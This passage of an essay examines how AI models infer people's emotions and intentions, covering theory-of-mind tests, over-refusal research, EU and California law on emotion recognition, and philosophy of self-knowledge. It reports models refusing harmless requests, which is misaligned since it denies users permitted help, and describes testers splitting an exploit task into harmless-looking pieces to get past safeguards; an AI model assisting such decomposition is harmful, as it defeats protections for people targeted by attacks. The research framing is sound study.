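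A model that can tell what a person knows may still fail to predict or judge what that person does. In *SimpleToM* (2024), Yuling Gu and colleagues wrote short stories, such as one about a shopper who picks up a sealed tube of crisps that have gone mouldy. GPT-4o was right about 96% of the time when asked whether the person knew of the problem. It was right only about half the time when asked what the person would do next, and about 15% of the time when asked whether the person's behaviour was reasonable.

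Researchers disagree about what these results measure. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Jennifer Hu, Felix Sosa and Ullman (2025) trace much of the dispute to the unsettled question of whether a model needs to give the answers people give or to reach them by similar reasoning. Newer models probably solve most of these stories, but that alone would not end the dispute, because published tests and their answers also end up in training data. A more basic limitation for attribution is that the stories' writers decide what each character believes and supply the facts needed to work it out, which nobody has done for the woman's message.

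A game with hidden roles comes a little closer, because players have to infer something that nobody tells them. In *Inferring Latent Intentions* (Quan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), models play a six-player game. Five players receive the same word, such as "banana", and the sixth, the spy, receives a related one, such as "apple". Each player sees only their own word, so even the spy doesn't know who the spy is. Each round, the players describe their words in one sentence, without lying, then vote to remove a suspect. The spy wins if they survive until two players are left or if the vote ties three rounds in a row.

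The researchers built three kinds of player from each of four models: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Mistral-Medium and Mixtral-8x22B. The basic player read the descriptions and went straight to its own description or vote. The attributional player first formed a hypothesis about which word each player held, including itself, and then worked out what to do if the hypothesis was true. This two-step design borrows from the psychology of quick inference followed by correction. The most elaborate player also used a theorem prover, a program that checks logical arguments, to test whether other players' descriptions fitted its own word, and it revised its guess at the opposing word after each vote.

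As spies, the basic players won 9.58% of their games on average, the attributional players 13.75% and the players with the theorem prover 17.08%. At 30 games per model and pairing, that is 23, 33 and 41 wins out of 240. The attributional players' ten-game lead over the basic players could easily be luck. The comparison was also uneven because spies never faced citizens of their own kind, so the basic spies met the strongest opponents. But the players with the theorem prover also did best when every spy faced GPT-4o-mini, so their advantage is probably real.

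All three rates are low because the models playing as citizens found the spy much more often than they would have by chance, which is encouraging. If everyone had voted at random, with ties broken by lot, a spy would have survived four removals one time in three.

However, they were looking for a role that the dealer had assigned, and Quan and colleagues acknowledge that the game reduces intention to a choice between spy and citizen. The players could not lie, and the researchers knew which of the two answers was correct. The paper's example of a real inference is harder. A chief executive cancels a signing and announces that the firm is "evaluating all strategic options", and an adviser has to decide whether the executive is trying to start a bidding war or delaying to check the accounts. There may be other explanations the adviser has not thought of, and the executive may never say which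 was true.

### When a harmless request sounds dangerous

A model can also act on an unstated, mistaken view of someone's intentions by refusing to help. The usual example is "How to kill a python process", which is about stopping a computer program. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) explains that safety training can make a model reject such requests because they look like harmful ones. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) gives similar examples, including "shoot" in a competitive game and "liquidate assets" in venture capital.

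Refusals like these can come from different mistakes. A model that takes "kill a python" to mean hurting a snake has misunderstood the communicative intention. A model that refuses a chemistry question about morphine because it takes the student for a drug maker has understood the request but attributed a further intention without good grounds. A refusal can also involve no view of the person, because a developer may decide that some information is too dangerous to give to anyone. A pharmacist who won't sell a drug without a prescription likewise isn't accusing the customer of anything.

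Researchers measure unnecessary refusals with collections of harmless requests that sound risky. One of the best known, XSTest, has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones, according to *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026). Most of these tests score each prompt separately, so *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) adds paraphrases to see whether rewording alone can turn an answer into a refusal. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) adds multi-turn conversations to test whether a model uses the context.

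Models differ widely in how often they refuse harmless requests. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open models, many of them old, and found refusal rates from 0.26% to 40.70% on one test. Llama-3-8B refused to help someone plan a website for debate about free speech. When a person wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, it declined to produce anything discriminatory, which missed the person's meaning entirely.

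Current commercial models do far better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, gives these rates for harmless requests on sensitive subjects in seven languages:

| Model | Refused, model on its own | Refused, on claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% |

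Users get more refusals than these figures suggest, because Anthropic ran the tests without the separate filters it adds to its products. Anthropic expects the cybersecurity filters on Fable 5.1 to keep blocking some harmless requests. In August it cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce such errors, but still blocked some virology and toxicology requests (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). The remaining blocks depend on a request's subject, so they can stop a virologist regardless of how the filter would judge their motives.

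A low refusal rate might only mean that a model helps everybody. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, therefore separate two things with a method from the psychology of perception:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

*H* is the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses, and *F* is the share of safe requests that it refuses. The function *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A higher *d′* means the model better distinguishes unsafe requests from safe ones, and a lower *c* means it is more likely to refuse any request.

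They gave 13 models various standing instructions. Telling a model to prioritise refusing unsafe requests, instead of answering directly, made all 13 readier to refuse, and average *c* fell from .553 to .302. Instructions had much smaller and less consistent effects on *d′*, which depended mostly on the model. With a *d′* of 2.4, close to the averages they report, that fall in *c* would raise refusals of unsafe requests from about 74% to 82%, and refusals of safe ones from about 4% to 7%. The instruction makes the model more suspicious without making it a better judge. (The evidence is thin for the newest models, since GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered only 28 to 30 requests.)

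This also explains why Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between refusing harmless requests and helping with harmful ones. Changing one model's instructions reduces one error but increases the other, while a model that is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones can make fewer of both errors. Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.80% of harmless requests and helped with 0.16% of harmful ones, while Airavata-7B refused 40.70% of harmless requests and helped with 11.70% of harmful ones.

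The base-rate problem applies here too. If 100 of every 10,000 alarming-sounding requests are unsafe, and a model refuses 82% of the unsafe ones and 6.7% of the safe ones, it refuses 82 unsafe requests and about 663 safe ones. Only 11% of its refusals would be warranted.

### The same words from different people

Most of these tests label the request rather than the person who sends it. A locked-out tenant, a crime novelist and a burglar can all ask how to open a particular lock, in the same words and wanting the same explanation. Even a perfect interpretation of the question gives a model almost no evidence about which of them is asking. Unless the person adds something that sets them apart, the best estimate of the chance that they are a burglar is the share of burglars among people who ask that question.

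Testers hired by Anthropic tried to get Fable 5.1 to help build working attacks on known software flaws. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the goal. In ten sessions, the testers split the job into individually harmless pieces, such as fixes, tests and explanations of how a type of flaw works, and never showed the model the target or the overall aim. In four of those sessions, they ended up with a working attack after a weaker model supplied the critical steps. Fable 5.1 had not misunderstood any of the requests. It could not have found the plan by reading the individual messages more skillfully, because the plan was in the testers' heads and in the other model's conversation.

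More conversation can help, because people reveal their plans as they go along. Anthropic's reviewers criticised the model for sometimes assisting before it had established what the user intended, and for being too easily reassured by an academic or historical framing. A stated purpose is evidence, but a person with a bad plan has every reason to state a good one. (Suicidal and violent intentions need separate treatment, because missing a sign of them can cost a life.)

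The man with the dinner message can usually judge what his partner intends better than the model he consults, because he knows whether she has written "do whatever you want" before and what happened when he did as he liked. The model may be better at explaining how most readers would take the phrase, especially if he is upset, but any claim that she is punishing him would be a guess based only on his account.

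## Where the law separates sentiment analysis from emotion recognition

Suppose the woman in the dinner example calls her phone company about a wrong bill. One program labels her "angry" based on a transcript of the call, and another gives her the same label based on the pitch and loudness of her voice. The European Union's AI Act classes the voice program as an emotion recognition system, which means extra legal duties for the company if it uses the program, but the Act probably doesn't class the transcript program as one.

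The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force in August 2024, but its rules start to apply on different dates. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, publishes non-binding guidelines on how it interprets the rules. The Court of Justice of the European Union ultimately decides what they mean.

### What counts as emotion recognition

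Article 3(39) defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system whose purpose is to identify or infer people's "emotions or intentions" from their biometric data. Each part of this definition is somewhat open to interpretation.

The word "purpose" is hard to apply to software that does several things. The Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, finds it unclear in *Red Lines under EU AI Act* how the law treats a tool that mainly transcribes meetings but can also infer emotions. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) partly answer this. A university may use eye-tracking software to catch cheats in an online exam, but it breaks the rules on emotion recognition in education if it also uses the software to detect anxiety, so a secondary use counts. A footnote suggests that the capability to infer emotions may be enough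 on its own when a company puts a product on the market.

Recital 18, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the Act, lists eleven emotions, including happiness, anger, contempt and amusement. The list is not exhaustive, and the Commission wants a broad reading. A company can't avoid the rules by reporting an "angry attitude" instead of anger. Scherer would count some of these attitudes as interpersonal stances rather than emotions, but the legal definition doesn't make that distinction. The Future of Privacy Forum complains that it is also unclear whether moods are covered. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) partly resolve this by classifying a smartwatch "mood monitor" as emotion recognition, with curiosity and boredom as examples of what it detects.

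Physical states such as pain and fatigue fall outside the definition, so a system that monitors a driver's eyes for drowsiness is not an emotion recognition system. The boundary is not always clear. The Commission describes the drowsy driver as someone who "loses focus", which counts as a physical state, but a school that uses AI to infer students' interest and attention from their faces is recognising emotions.

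The Act also distinguishes observing an expression from inferring an emotion from it. Recording that someone is smiling, frowning, whispering or raising their voice is not emotion recognition. A broadcaster may use software to count how often its newsreaders smile at the camera, but if the software labels a newsreader as happy, it has inferred an emotion.

This boundary depends on whether a description names an emotion, not on whether the emotion is expressed or felt. "She raised her voice" names no emotion, while "she sounds angry" names an expressed emotion and "she is angry" names a felt one. The Commission includes systems that find a person to be "showing" an angry attitude, so a company probably can't avoid the definition by reporting only how its customers sound.

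### The words and the typing

The law treats text and voice differently mainly because the last part of the definition requires biometric data. Article 3(34) defines biometric data as personal data that result from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. These characteristics include a person's face, fingerprints, voice, walk, heartbeat and way of using a keyboard.

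According to the Commission, an AI system that infers emotions from written text to determine the style or tone of an article does not use biometric data, but one that infers emotions from keystrokes does. If the woman types "Do whatever you want" on a laptop, a program can infer her emotions from her words without falling under the definition of emotion recognition, but not from how fast and hard she hits the keys.

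The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines biometric data more narrowly, covering only data that allow or confirm someone's unique identification. The Commission holds that each law keeps its own definition, so a program that detects anger in a voice uses biometric data under the AI Act even if it could never identify the speaker. The Future of Privacy Forum objects that recital 14 of the AI Act calls for an interpretation "in the light of" the GDPR. If the Court of Justice agreed with the Forum, many emotion detectors would fall outside the Act's rules because they don't identify anyone. The Commission repeated its broad view in its 2026 draft guidelines, writing that it doesn't matter whether a call centre's system is meant to identify the customer.

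### The ban at work and in education

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act prohibits selling or using AI systems to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. It has applied since 2 February 2025.

The article doesn't mention biometric data, so read alone, it would also ban employers from using AI to infer emotions from staff emails. The Commission reads a biometric condition into it to give the ban a similar scope to the Act's other rules on emotion recognition. An employer who analyses text for emotions is relying on that interpretation, which the Court of Justice could reject.

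"Workplace" includes online workspaces and temporary sites, and the ban protects trainees, volunteers, contractors and job applicants as well as employees. A call centre may not track its staff's anger through their voices. An employer also may not use the voices and faces on video calls to monitor a team's emotional tone, even to prevent conflict. In education, the ban covers institutions at every level, including online courses and admissions tests. Someone may learn Spanish at home with an app that recognises emotions, but a school may not require its pupils to use that app.

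Some training uses are allowed. A call-centre worker may practise with an emotion recognition system if the results don't reach the human resources department and can't affect promotion or assessment. Drama students may use one in role play if it doesn't affect their marks.

The Commission interprets the two exceptions narrowly:

- Medical reasons include helping autistic employees or students, and improving access for people who are blind or deaf. Therapeutic use requires a certified medical device. Software that looks for burnout or depression among staff remains prohibited, as does general monitoring of stress.
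- Safety means the protection of life and health, and not the prevention of theft or fraud. An employer might measure the anxiety of someone who operates a dangerous machine, but may not then use the data to judge that person's performance.

Even in these cases, the employer has to show a real need and check whether something less intrusive would work. Member states may also forbid medical uses at work altogether.

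### Customers, players and concert crowds

Outside work and education, emotion recognition is legal but belongs to the Act's "high-risk" class. Companies in this class have to meet requirements on matters such as risk management, documentation and human oversight. The draft guidelines include these examples:

- A call centre analyses customers' tone, pitch and volume to measure satisfaction or to transfer angry callers to a person.
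- A games company tracks players' faces and posture to find out which parts of a game frustrate them.
- Cameras at a concert look for aggressive moods so that the organisers can send more security staff.
- A smartwatch uses voice and heart rate to tell its wearer how they feel.

The smartwatch counts even if nobody but the wearer ever sees the result. The Commission calls the inference itself intrusive.

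These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 the EU agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems*. The guidelines are also provisional, and a final version is expected to be adopted at the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's newsletter article *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026).

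A simpler duty, in Article 50(3), did start on 2 August 2026. Anyone who uses an emotion recognition system professionally must inform the people exposed to it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published that July, explain that the notice must come no later than the first exposure and that people with disabilities must be able to understand it. It may be a sign, an icon or a spoken message. One of their examples is a pop-up before a computer game starts, telling players that the game records their faces and captures their emotions.

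The duty covers both live analysis and recordings analysed later, and it extends to children. Systems that the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating crime are exempt. Giving notice doesn't make an unlawful system lawful. The AI Act requires little detail in the notice and doesn't require the company to explain why it wants to know how people feel, although data protection law may.

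The Commission intended the notice to work together with the high-risk requirements. Because of the postponement, a company can analyse a customer's voice for anger after telling her, without meeting those requirements, for sixteen months. Other rules still apply, including data protection law and the Act's bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people.

### Does the ban cover intentions?

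The definition of an emotion recognition system covers "emotions or intentions", but Article 5(1)(f) prohibits only systems that infer emotions. The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that the ban seems to leave out intentions, and gives the example of software that monitors employees' faces in video calls to find out who intends to resign.

The Commission, by contrast, writes that the prohibition should include systems that identify or infer "emotions or intentions" (paragraph 245) and that both terms should have a wide meaning (paragraph 247). The Dutch data protection authority also includes intentions.

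Neither the Act nor the Commission defines an intention, and the examples don't help much. In one, a system infers from a student's voice or gestures that the student is furious and about to become violent. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that "furious" names an emotion, while "about to become violent" is a prediction about an act. Even that prediction isn't clearly about an intention, since furious people can lash out without planning to. A clearer example is a bank using cameras to conclude that someone is about to commit a robbery. The bank may do this because the ban doesn't protect customers, provided that it doesn't track its employees and has sufficient safeguards.

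The wording favours the Future of Privacy Forum. Legislators who wrote "emotions or intentions" in one article could have repeated it in the other. The Commission's best argument is that the two articles should be consistent, which is also its argument for limiting the ban to biometric data. Taking that limit from the definition, which helps employers, without also taking the word "intentions", which helps workers, would be odd. A court might still do so, because it may hesitate to extend a prohibition beyond its text when breaches carry penalties.

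Many systems would break the ban either way. For example, software that predicts resignations by first classifying who looks unhappy infers an emotion. The dispute matters for software that is trained directly on recordings of people who later resigned and never produces a label such as "unhappy". Even if the ban doesn't cover it, such software is still an emotion recognition system under Article 3(39), so the high-risk requirements and the duty to inform would apply.

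### California bans the inference, whatever the data

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's AB 1883 on 30 September 2026. The enacted text, given in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026), bars employers from using an AI surveillance tool on employees to recognise an individual's emotional state or to make "inferences or predictions" about it. It also bars them from using such tools to collect neural data, meaning measurements of nervous system activity.

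A "workplace surveillance tool" is any system that collects employees' data, activities, communications, actions, biometrics or behaviours by means other than a person's direct observation. Because this definition covers communications as well as biometrics, the ban would apply to a program that reads staff messages to infer who is angry, as it would to one that listens to their voices. No court has yet confirmed this reading.

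An earlier draft was much closer to the EU's approach. The March version, which the California Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment analysed in *AB 1883* (2026), prohibited "emotion recognition technology", defined as AI that analyses a worker's biometric data and physical state, such as facial expressions, vocal intonation, gait, heart rate and skin conductance. In April legislators replaced the list of forbidden technologies with a list of forbidden practices. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its *AB 1883* (2026), describes the new wording as "largely technology neutral". The change was meant to clarify that employers could keep their surveillance equipment as long as they didn't use it for the forbidden purposes. The change also removed the biometric condition, which may matter more than this clarification.

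Neither committee's analysis discusses whether an AI system may score the mood of staff chat. A group of local governments worried about the workplace messaging programs Teams and Slack, but they were objecting to a different part of the bill, about inferring who takes part in legally protected activities such as union organising. Supporters of the bill were concerned about text as well as faces. They mentioned Perceptyx, a company that analyses employee surveys and, they said, claimed it could produce a "union vulnerability index".

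The law is narrower than the EU's ban in other respects. It protects employees but doesn't mention job applicants, and it doesn't expressly include independent contractors, as earlier drafts did. It doesn't cover students as such. It also exempts work under certain federal requirements on aircraft, defence or space. The Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor can enforce it, with a penalty of up to $500 per violation. Legislators removed a provision that would have let employees sue.

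The safety exception is hard to interpret. In the April version, an employer could use a surveillance tool for safety only if it did not infer emotions. The final text permits a tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the ban. The word "otherwise" suggests that a safety tool is lawful even if it does infer emotions. Business groups had asked to be allowed to use software that detects shouting or calls for help, and the final wording seems to allow it. An employer might also try to present routine stress monitoring as a safety measure, which the Commission rules out in Europe.

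AB 1883 does not specify a start date. California laws without one generally take effect on 1 January of the following year, according to the law firm Wiley's *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*, so AB 1883 should apply from 1 January 2027. California Employment Law Report's *2027's Potential New Employment Laws Are Sitting on Governor Newsom's Desk* (2026) listed it among the possible new laws for that year.

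### Budapest Bank and data protection law

Text that falls outside the AI Act's definition is still subject to the GDPR if it concerns an identifiable person. The most relevant decision predates the Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Hungarian data protection authority found in 2022 that Budapest Bank had breached several of the GDPR's key principles and obligations by using AI to infer customers' and employees' emotions from their voices. The authority fined the bank and ordered it to stop using voice analysis to infer emotions.

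An organisation that relies on its own "legitimate interests" to process personal data has to weigh them against the interests of the people concerned. The authority required a separate balancing for the employees, stressing that they are vulnerable because they are subordinate to their employer. The AI Act's ban later relied on similar reasoning.

The authority reached this result without explicitly classifying the voice data as biometric. It treated them as ordinary personal data that needed closer scrutiny because of the risks of AI. A regulator could therefore ask a company that analyses only transcripts the same questions about necessity and the position of its staff. Good answers could justify the analysis, whereas the AI Act's ban makes no exception for a good business reason.

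### A transcript, a recording, a staff chat and a voice assistant

The table shows how the rules probably apply to some common cases. It leaves out the GDPR, which can apply to all of them.

| Case | EU ban | EU high-risk class and notice | AB 1883 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's words in a transcript | No | Probably not | No |
| Customer's voice | No | Yes | No |
| Call-centre worker's words in a transcript | Probably not | Probably not | Probably yes |
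| Call-centre worker's voice | Yes | Already banned | Yes |
| Staff chat scored for morale, words only | Probably not | Probably not | Yes if it infers individuals' emotions |
| Voice assistant that comments on the user's mood | Possibly, at work or in education | Depends on its purpose | Possibly, if an employer uses it on staff |

The better view is that a transcript is not biometric data, because the words a person chose are not a characteristic of their voice, though someone could argue that it is, because it is produced by technical processing of a voice. The answer changes if the transcript also marks pauses, laughter or shouting, as some programs do. Noting that a caller shouted is only an observation, but if the system uses that mark to conclude that she was angry, it infers an emotion from a characteristic of her voice. A company that wants to stay outside the definition of emotion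 recognition would have to remove such marks before the analysis.

A call usually involves a customer and an employee, whom the law protects differently. The company may analyse the customer's voice for anger if it informs her, but it may not analyse the employee's. If it can record the two sides separately, it can limit the analysis to the customer's side. When a system aimed at other people also picks up employees, the Commission regards it as outside the ban, provided that the company uses safeguards and the employees don't suffer for it. The Commission's examples are security staff in a stadium and employees in a hospital, but the reasoning would fit a call centre.

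This would not protect a system used on the staff. AB 1883's supporters described software from Verint (formerly Cogito) that monitored whether call-centre workers at two American insurers sounded happy and receptive, and reported to supervisors which workers had received the most suggestions. In the EU, an employer could hardly call that personal training, because the results go to people who evaluate the workers.

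Suppose a company has a language model read its internal messages every week and give each department a morale score. The Commission interprets the EU ban as not covering this if the model uses only the words, but the ban applies if the model also uses typing rhythm.

In California, whether AB 1883 applies to a group score may depend on how the company produces it. The bill concerns "an individual's emotional state", so a company could argue that a score for forty people is not about any of them. That argument is weak if the model first labels one employee bitter and another content, and then averages the labels. The European Commission similarly holds that screening individual faces and voices to assess the mood of a stadium audience infers people's emotions, while measuring the general noise does not. A company has a stronger defence if its model only counts how many messages mention unpaid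 overtime, since the count shows what employees are complaining about.

The company could also argue that it measures the emotion expressed in a message, not the writer's emotional state. "This message sounds angry" is a claim about wording, and an employee can write an angry message on a colleague's behalf without being angry. But a manager who receives a weekly list of the angriest writers will read it as information about those people. A court would probably look at what the employer used the tool for.

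Many current voice assistants process speech directly. Suppose a user says "I'm fine" in a shaking voice, and the assistant replies, "You sound upset." The assistant has inferred an emotion from her voice, though its developer may have built it just to answer questions.

The Commission addresses only the related case of AI companions. These are not high-risk as a class, but a companion may be if its provider intends it to recognise emotions from voice or video calls. An advertisement for an assistant that "knows how you feel" would be good evidence of that intention. A general model that picked up the ability in training and uses it now and then is much harder to classify. Its developer may forbid emotion recognition in the usage policy, which would support the claim that the system has another purpose, although it wouldn't stop the model from inferring emotions in its replies.

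The setting also matters. If an employer gives staff the assistant and receives summaries of their moods, the ban should apply, even if the model is general-purpose. If the assistant only answers questions and shares its remarks only with the person speaking, the case is unclear. If a man at home plays his partner's voice message to an assistant and asks whether she is angry, he has no duty to inform her, because the Act's duties for users of AI don't cover personal, non-professional activity. This exemption doesn't change the developer's duties.

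### Accuracy, intrusiveness and power

Recital 44 justifies the EU's rules partly by the weak scientific basis for emotion recognition, in terms that echo Barrett and colleagues' review of research on faces. If accuracy were the only reason, though, it would be strange to limit the rules to biometric data.

Some evidence supports treating voice more strictly than text, because in the studies of everyday speech, the sound revealed less than the words about how speakers said they felt. But readers and language models also often disagreed with authors about the emotions in their own posts, and one popular text classifier wrongly labelled tweets as angry far more often when they were in African American Vernacular English. An employer who scored staff chat with that classifier could treat Black employees unfairly without using any biometric data. The evidence supports caution about both kinds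 of system and does not justify banning one at work while leaving the other to general privacy law.

The same software is legal to use on customers but illegal to use on staff. Accuracy can't explain this difference either, because the software would make about as many mistakes about both groups. The Commission's explanation is the imbalance of power at work and in education. A customer who dislikes having her voice analysed may be able to use another company, while an employee who objects risks her income and a student risks her degree.

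Even a perfect emotion detector would not remove the objection. A supervisor who could reliably tell which employees resented him would have more power over them than one whose software guessed. Oakland Privacy, which supported AB 1883, wrote that how people feel on a given day is part of "what privacy is made of". The Privacy and Consumer Protection committee called the forbidden practices "particularly invasive and scientifically questionable", but it did not decide whether the tools work as advertised and supported the restrictions regardless.

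The best argument for drawing the line at biometric data is that measuring it is more intrusive than analysing text. People choose their words, and they write messages for someone to read. They have far less control over a trembling voice or a racing heart, and don't usually offer these as information, so a program that measures them may reveal something the person was trying to hide. The line is also fairly easy to apply, since a company can check what kind of data goes into its system. A rule that covered every inference from text would affect much ordinary software, from review analysis to writing assistants that warn an employee that her email sounds angry. An employer who provides such an assistant may now need legal advice about it because of AB 1883.

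But the defence is weaker at work. Employees often have to use the company's chat, and may not be able to choose their words freely if they know software is scoring them for cheerfulness. Their messages also accumulate for years and can reveal what they think of management or a union. These concerns about power apply whether the company analyses voices or text. An employer can avoid the EU ban by transcribing its staff's calls, deleting the audio and analysing the words, which may leave the same label, "angry", in an employee's file.

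European data protection authorities wanted a broader rule. In a joint opinion on the proposed Act, quoted by the Future of Privacy Forum, they called the use of AI to infer emotions "highly undesirable" and recommended a general prohibition, with exceptions for purposes such as health and research. The EU has since gone beyond biometric data for one group of workers. Its Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by December 2026, bars companies such as delivery platforms from using automated monitoring to process any personal data on workers' emotional or psychological state. The ban also covers text, such as a courier's written complaint to the app.

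## The arguments for and against attribution

Neither the AI Act nor AB 1883 stops a man at home from pasting his partner's text message into a chatbot and asking whether she is angry. There are good arguments both for and against the view that the chatbot should tell him.

### The case against

The objection to attribution runs as follows:

1. A claim about what someone feels or intends needs good evidence or that person's agreement.
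2. Words alone seldom provide good evidence.
3. A mistaken claim does harm, and the person may be unable to correct it.
4. So a language model should not make such claims.

This would still let a model say that a message reads as resigned, but it would rule out a lot of ordinary conversation. People tell each other "you must be exhausted" with little evidence and without permission, and hardly anyone minds. If claims about minds need more support than claims about traffic, that is presumably because people usually know their own minds better than others do.

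### How far people know their own minds

Philosophers call this special standing first-person authority. Few now think that people are infallible about all their mental states, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003), revised in November 2026. In its example, a therapist wrongly tells Kate that she distrusts her mother. Kate believes him, so she is mistaken about her own attitude. The most widely accepted view is that people know their own minds more securely than they know the world around them, though not with certainty.

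Some philosophers think self-knowledge is less special than that. Peter Carruthers proposes that people interpret themselves with the same mental system they use to interpret others. Even on his account, the woman in the dinner example is still better placed than the chatbot to interpret herself, because she has evidence that nobody else has, including her sensations and what she says silently to herself. The chatbot has only one message and her partner's story.

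How much authority she has depends on the question. In a 1977 paper, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described people who chose between identical products and explained their choice by the product's quality, when its position had apparently determined their choice. Wilson later accepted that such results concern the unconscious causes of decisions and don't show that people are wrong about their conscious states. The woman may therefore know that she is annoyed but be wrong that football is the reason, and a friend who suggests that she is just tired could be right.

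Her intentions are different again. Some philosophers hold that intending is something people do, unlike an itch, which happens to them. If she hasn't decided whether to bring up the dinner again, she can settle the question by deciding, while a reader can only predict her decision.

Another view, sometimes attributed to Wittgenstein, holds that first-person authority is a social convention and doesn't come from better knowledge. Someone who answers "I believe it's raining" with "no, you don't" has misunderstood how people use such sentences. On this view, a chatbot should normally accept a user's "I'm not angry", even if it has a good record of detecting anger.

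A model therefore most needs good evidence or the person's agreement when it contradicts what they have said about themselves, and needs it less when they have said nothing. Agreement is also less reassuring than it seems, since Kate agreed with her therapist.

### When a machine tells people how they feel

Machines can lead people into something like Kate's mistake. *On Being Told How We Feel* (2018) describes an experiment in which 64 people received feedback from a sensor that measured electrical activity in the skin. The system presented the readings as a sign of being "alert and engaged", as a sign of being "stressed", or without interpretation. The interpretation significantly changed how people described their emotions. They deferred to the system even though they had ways of testing it, and some overrode their own judgment because they thought it had privileged information about their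 emotions.

A chatbot's remark that "you sound stressed" could affect people less than a sensor reading would, because a sensor probably seems more scientific. It could also affect them more, because a chatbot can give reasons.

Some people do object when a system seems to misread their emotions. In *Emotionally Aware Moderation* (2025), one group of participants saw a dashboard that analysed their own emotions. Of that group, 58.3% appreciated the system or the idea of it, but four people said the analysis didn't match what they felt. That count would miss anyone who accepted a wrong reading. If a model suggests an emotion and the user replies "yes, I suppose I am", that is only weak evidence that the model was right.

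### Evidence, harm and disbelief

Readers and models often disagree with writers about what curt or ambiguous messages express, so the claim that words are seldom good evidence of emotions or intentions holds for such messages. But when someone writes "I'm hurt that you'd rather watch football", a model can repeat the stated feeling back without guessing.

A mistake can cause practical harm, such as an unnecessary quarrel or a bad note in an employee's file. Disbelieving someone may also wrong them even when it causes no practical harm. Fricker's *Testimonial Injustice* (2007) describes the injustice of giving a speaker less credibility than they deserve because of the hearer's prejudice. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice*, the key type of prejudice is identity prejudice, which is prejudice about the speaker's social identity.

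Suppose a Black customer writes that she isn't angry and only wants her refund, but the company's software labels her angry because of her dialect. The software may not be prejudiced in the ordinary sense, but the people who labelled its training data may have been. A clerk who trusts the label over her word gives her less credibility than she deserves, which is testimonial injustice. If the software had labelled her angry before she said anything about her feelings, the label could still be biased, but it would not be testimonial injustice because there would be no testimony to disbelieve.

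Borgoni (2025), in *First-person Authority and Epistemic Injustice*, argues that failing to defer to someone's first-person authority isn't testimonial injustice, because it harms the person as an autonomous agent and not only as a source of knowledge. This account better explains what is wrong with an app that disbelieves everyone equally. An app that keeps telling a man who has chosen to live alone that he is lonely need not be prejudiced against any group, but it treats a decision about his own life as a symptom. Fricker's account still seems to describe the refund case better, because the customer's dialect is the reason nobody believes her.

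People can correct a mistaken attribution only if they know about it. A user who reads "you sound frustrated" can reply "I'm not." The woman in the dinner example may never learn what the chatbot told her partner, and an employee may never see her score.

The premises therefore support a narrower rule than a ban on all such claims. A model should not assert that someone has a feeling or a plan when the person didn't say so and can't answer, and somebody may act on the claim.

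### Objections that grow with accuracy

Better models would weaken most of the objections so far because they would make fewer mistakes, but they would strengthen the objections about privacy and manipulation. Suppose 10 of a company's 100 employees are secretly unhappy, and a model tells their manager who seems unhappy. A poor model identifies three of them and wrongly flags nine other people. A better one identifies nine and wrongly flags one. The better model mislabels fewer people, but it exposes six more employees' private feelings to the manager.

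Someone who writes "I'm fine" may be choosing not to discuss their feelings, and a model that accurately infers those feelings takes that choice away. A defender of attribution could reply that perceptive friends make the same inferences. But a friend usually cares about the person, can keep quiet, and doesn't hold a searchable record of a whole department's moods.

Manipulation is, roughly, getting people to do something by exploiting a weakness instead of giving them a reason. A shop that can tell when a customer is lonely can send an offer at that moment. If a chatbot correctly tells the man that his partner gives way when she feels guilty, he has learned how to win their next argument, whereas a wrong reading would be much less useful to him.

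He could use the same knowledge to apologise, so the objection is partly to how people use the model's inferences. But the model can't control that, and the woman bears the risk. The objection is weaker when users ask how their own messages come across, since they are learning about themselves. Even then, the company behind the chatbot could use the inferences to keep them talking.

### The case for

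Defenders of attribution can set out their argument in the same way:

1. Understanding a message requires some attribution.
2. People ask for readings of other people's messages and use them.
3. If a model refuses, they rely on their own guess, which may be worse.
4. A flat reply to evident grief is also a failure.
5. So a model should sometimes attribute emotions and intentions.

The claim about understanding is correct for communicative intentions. A coding assistant that receives "Fine. Do whatever you want" can't continue until it decides whether the user is giving permission. This is enough to rule out a total ban on attribution, but it doesn't justify claims about the user's mood or further plans, which the assistant usually doesn't need to make.

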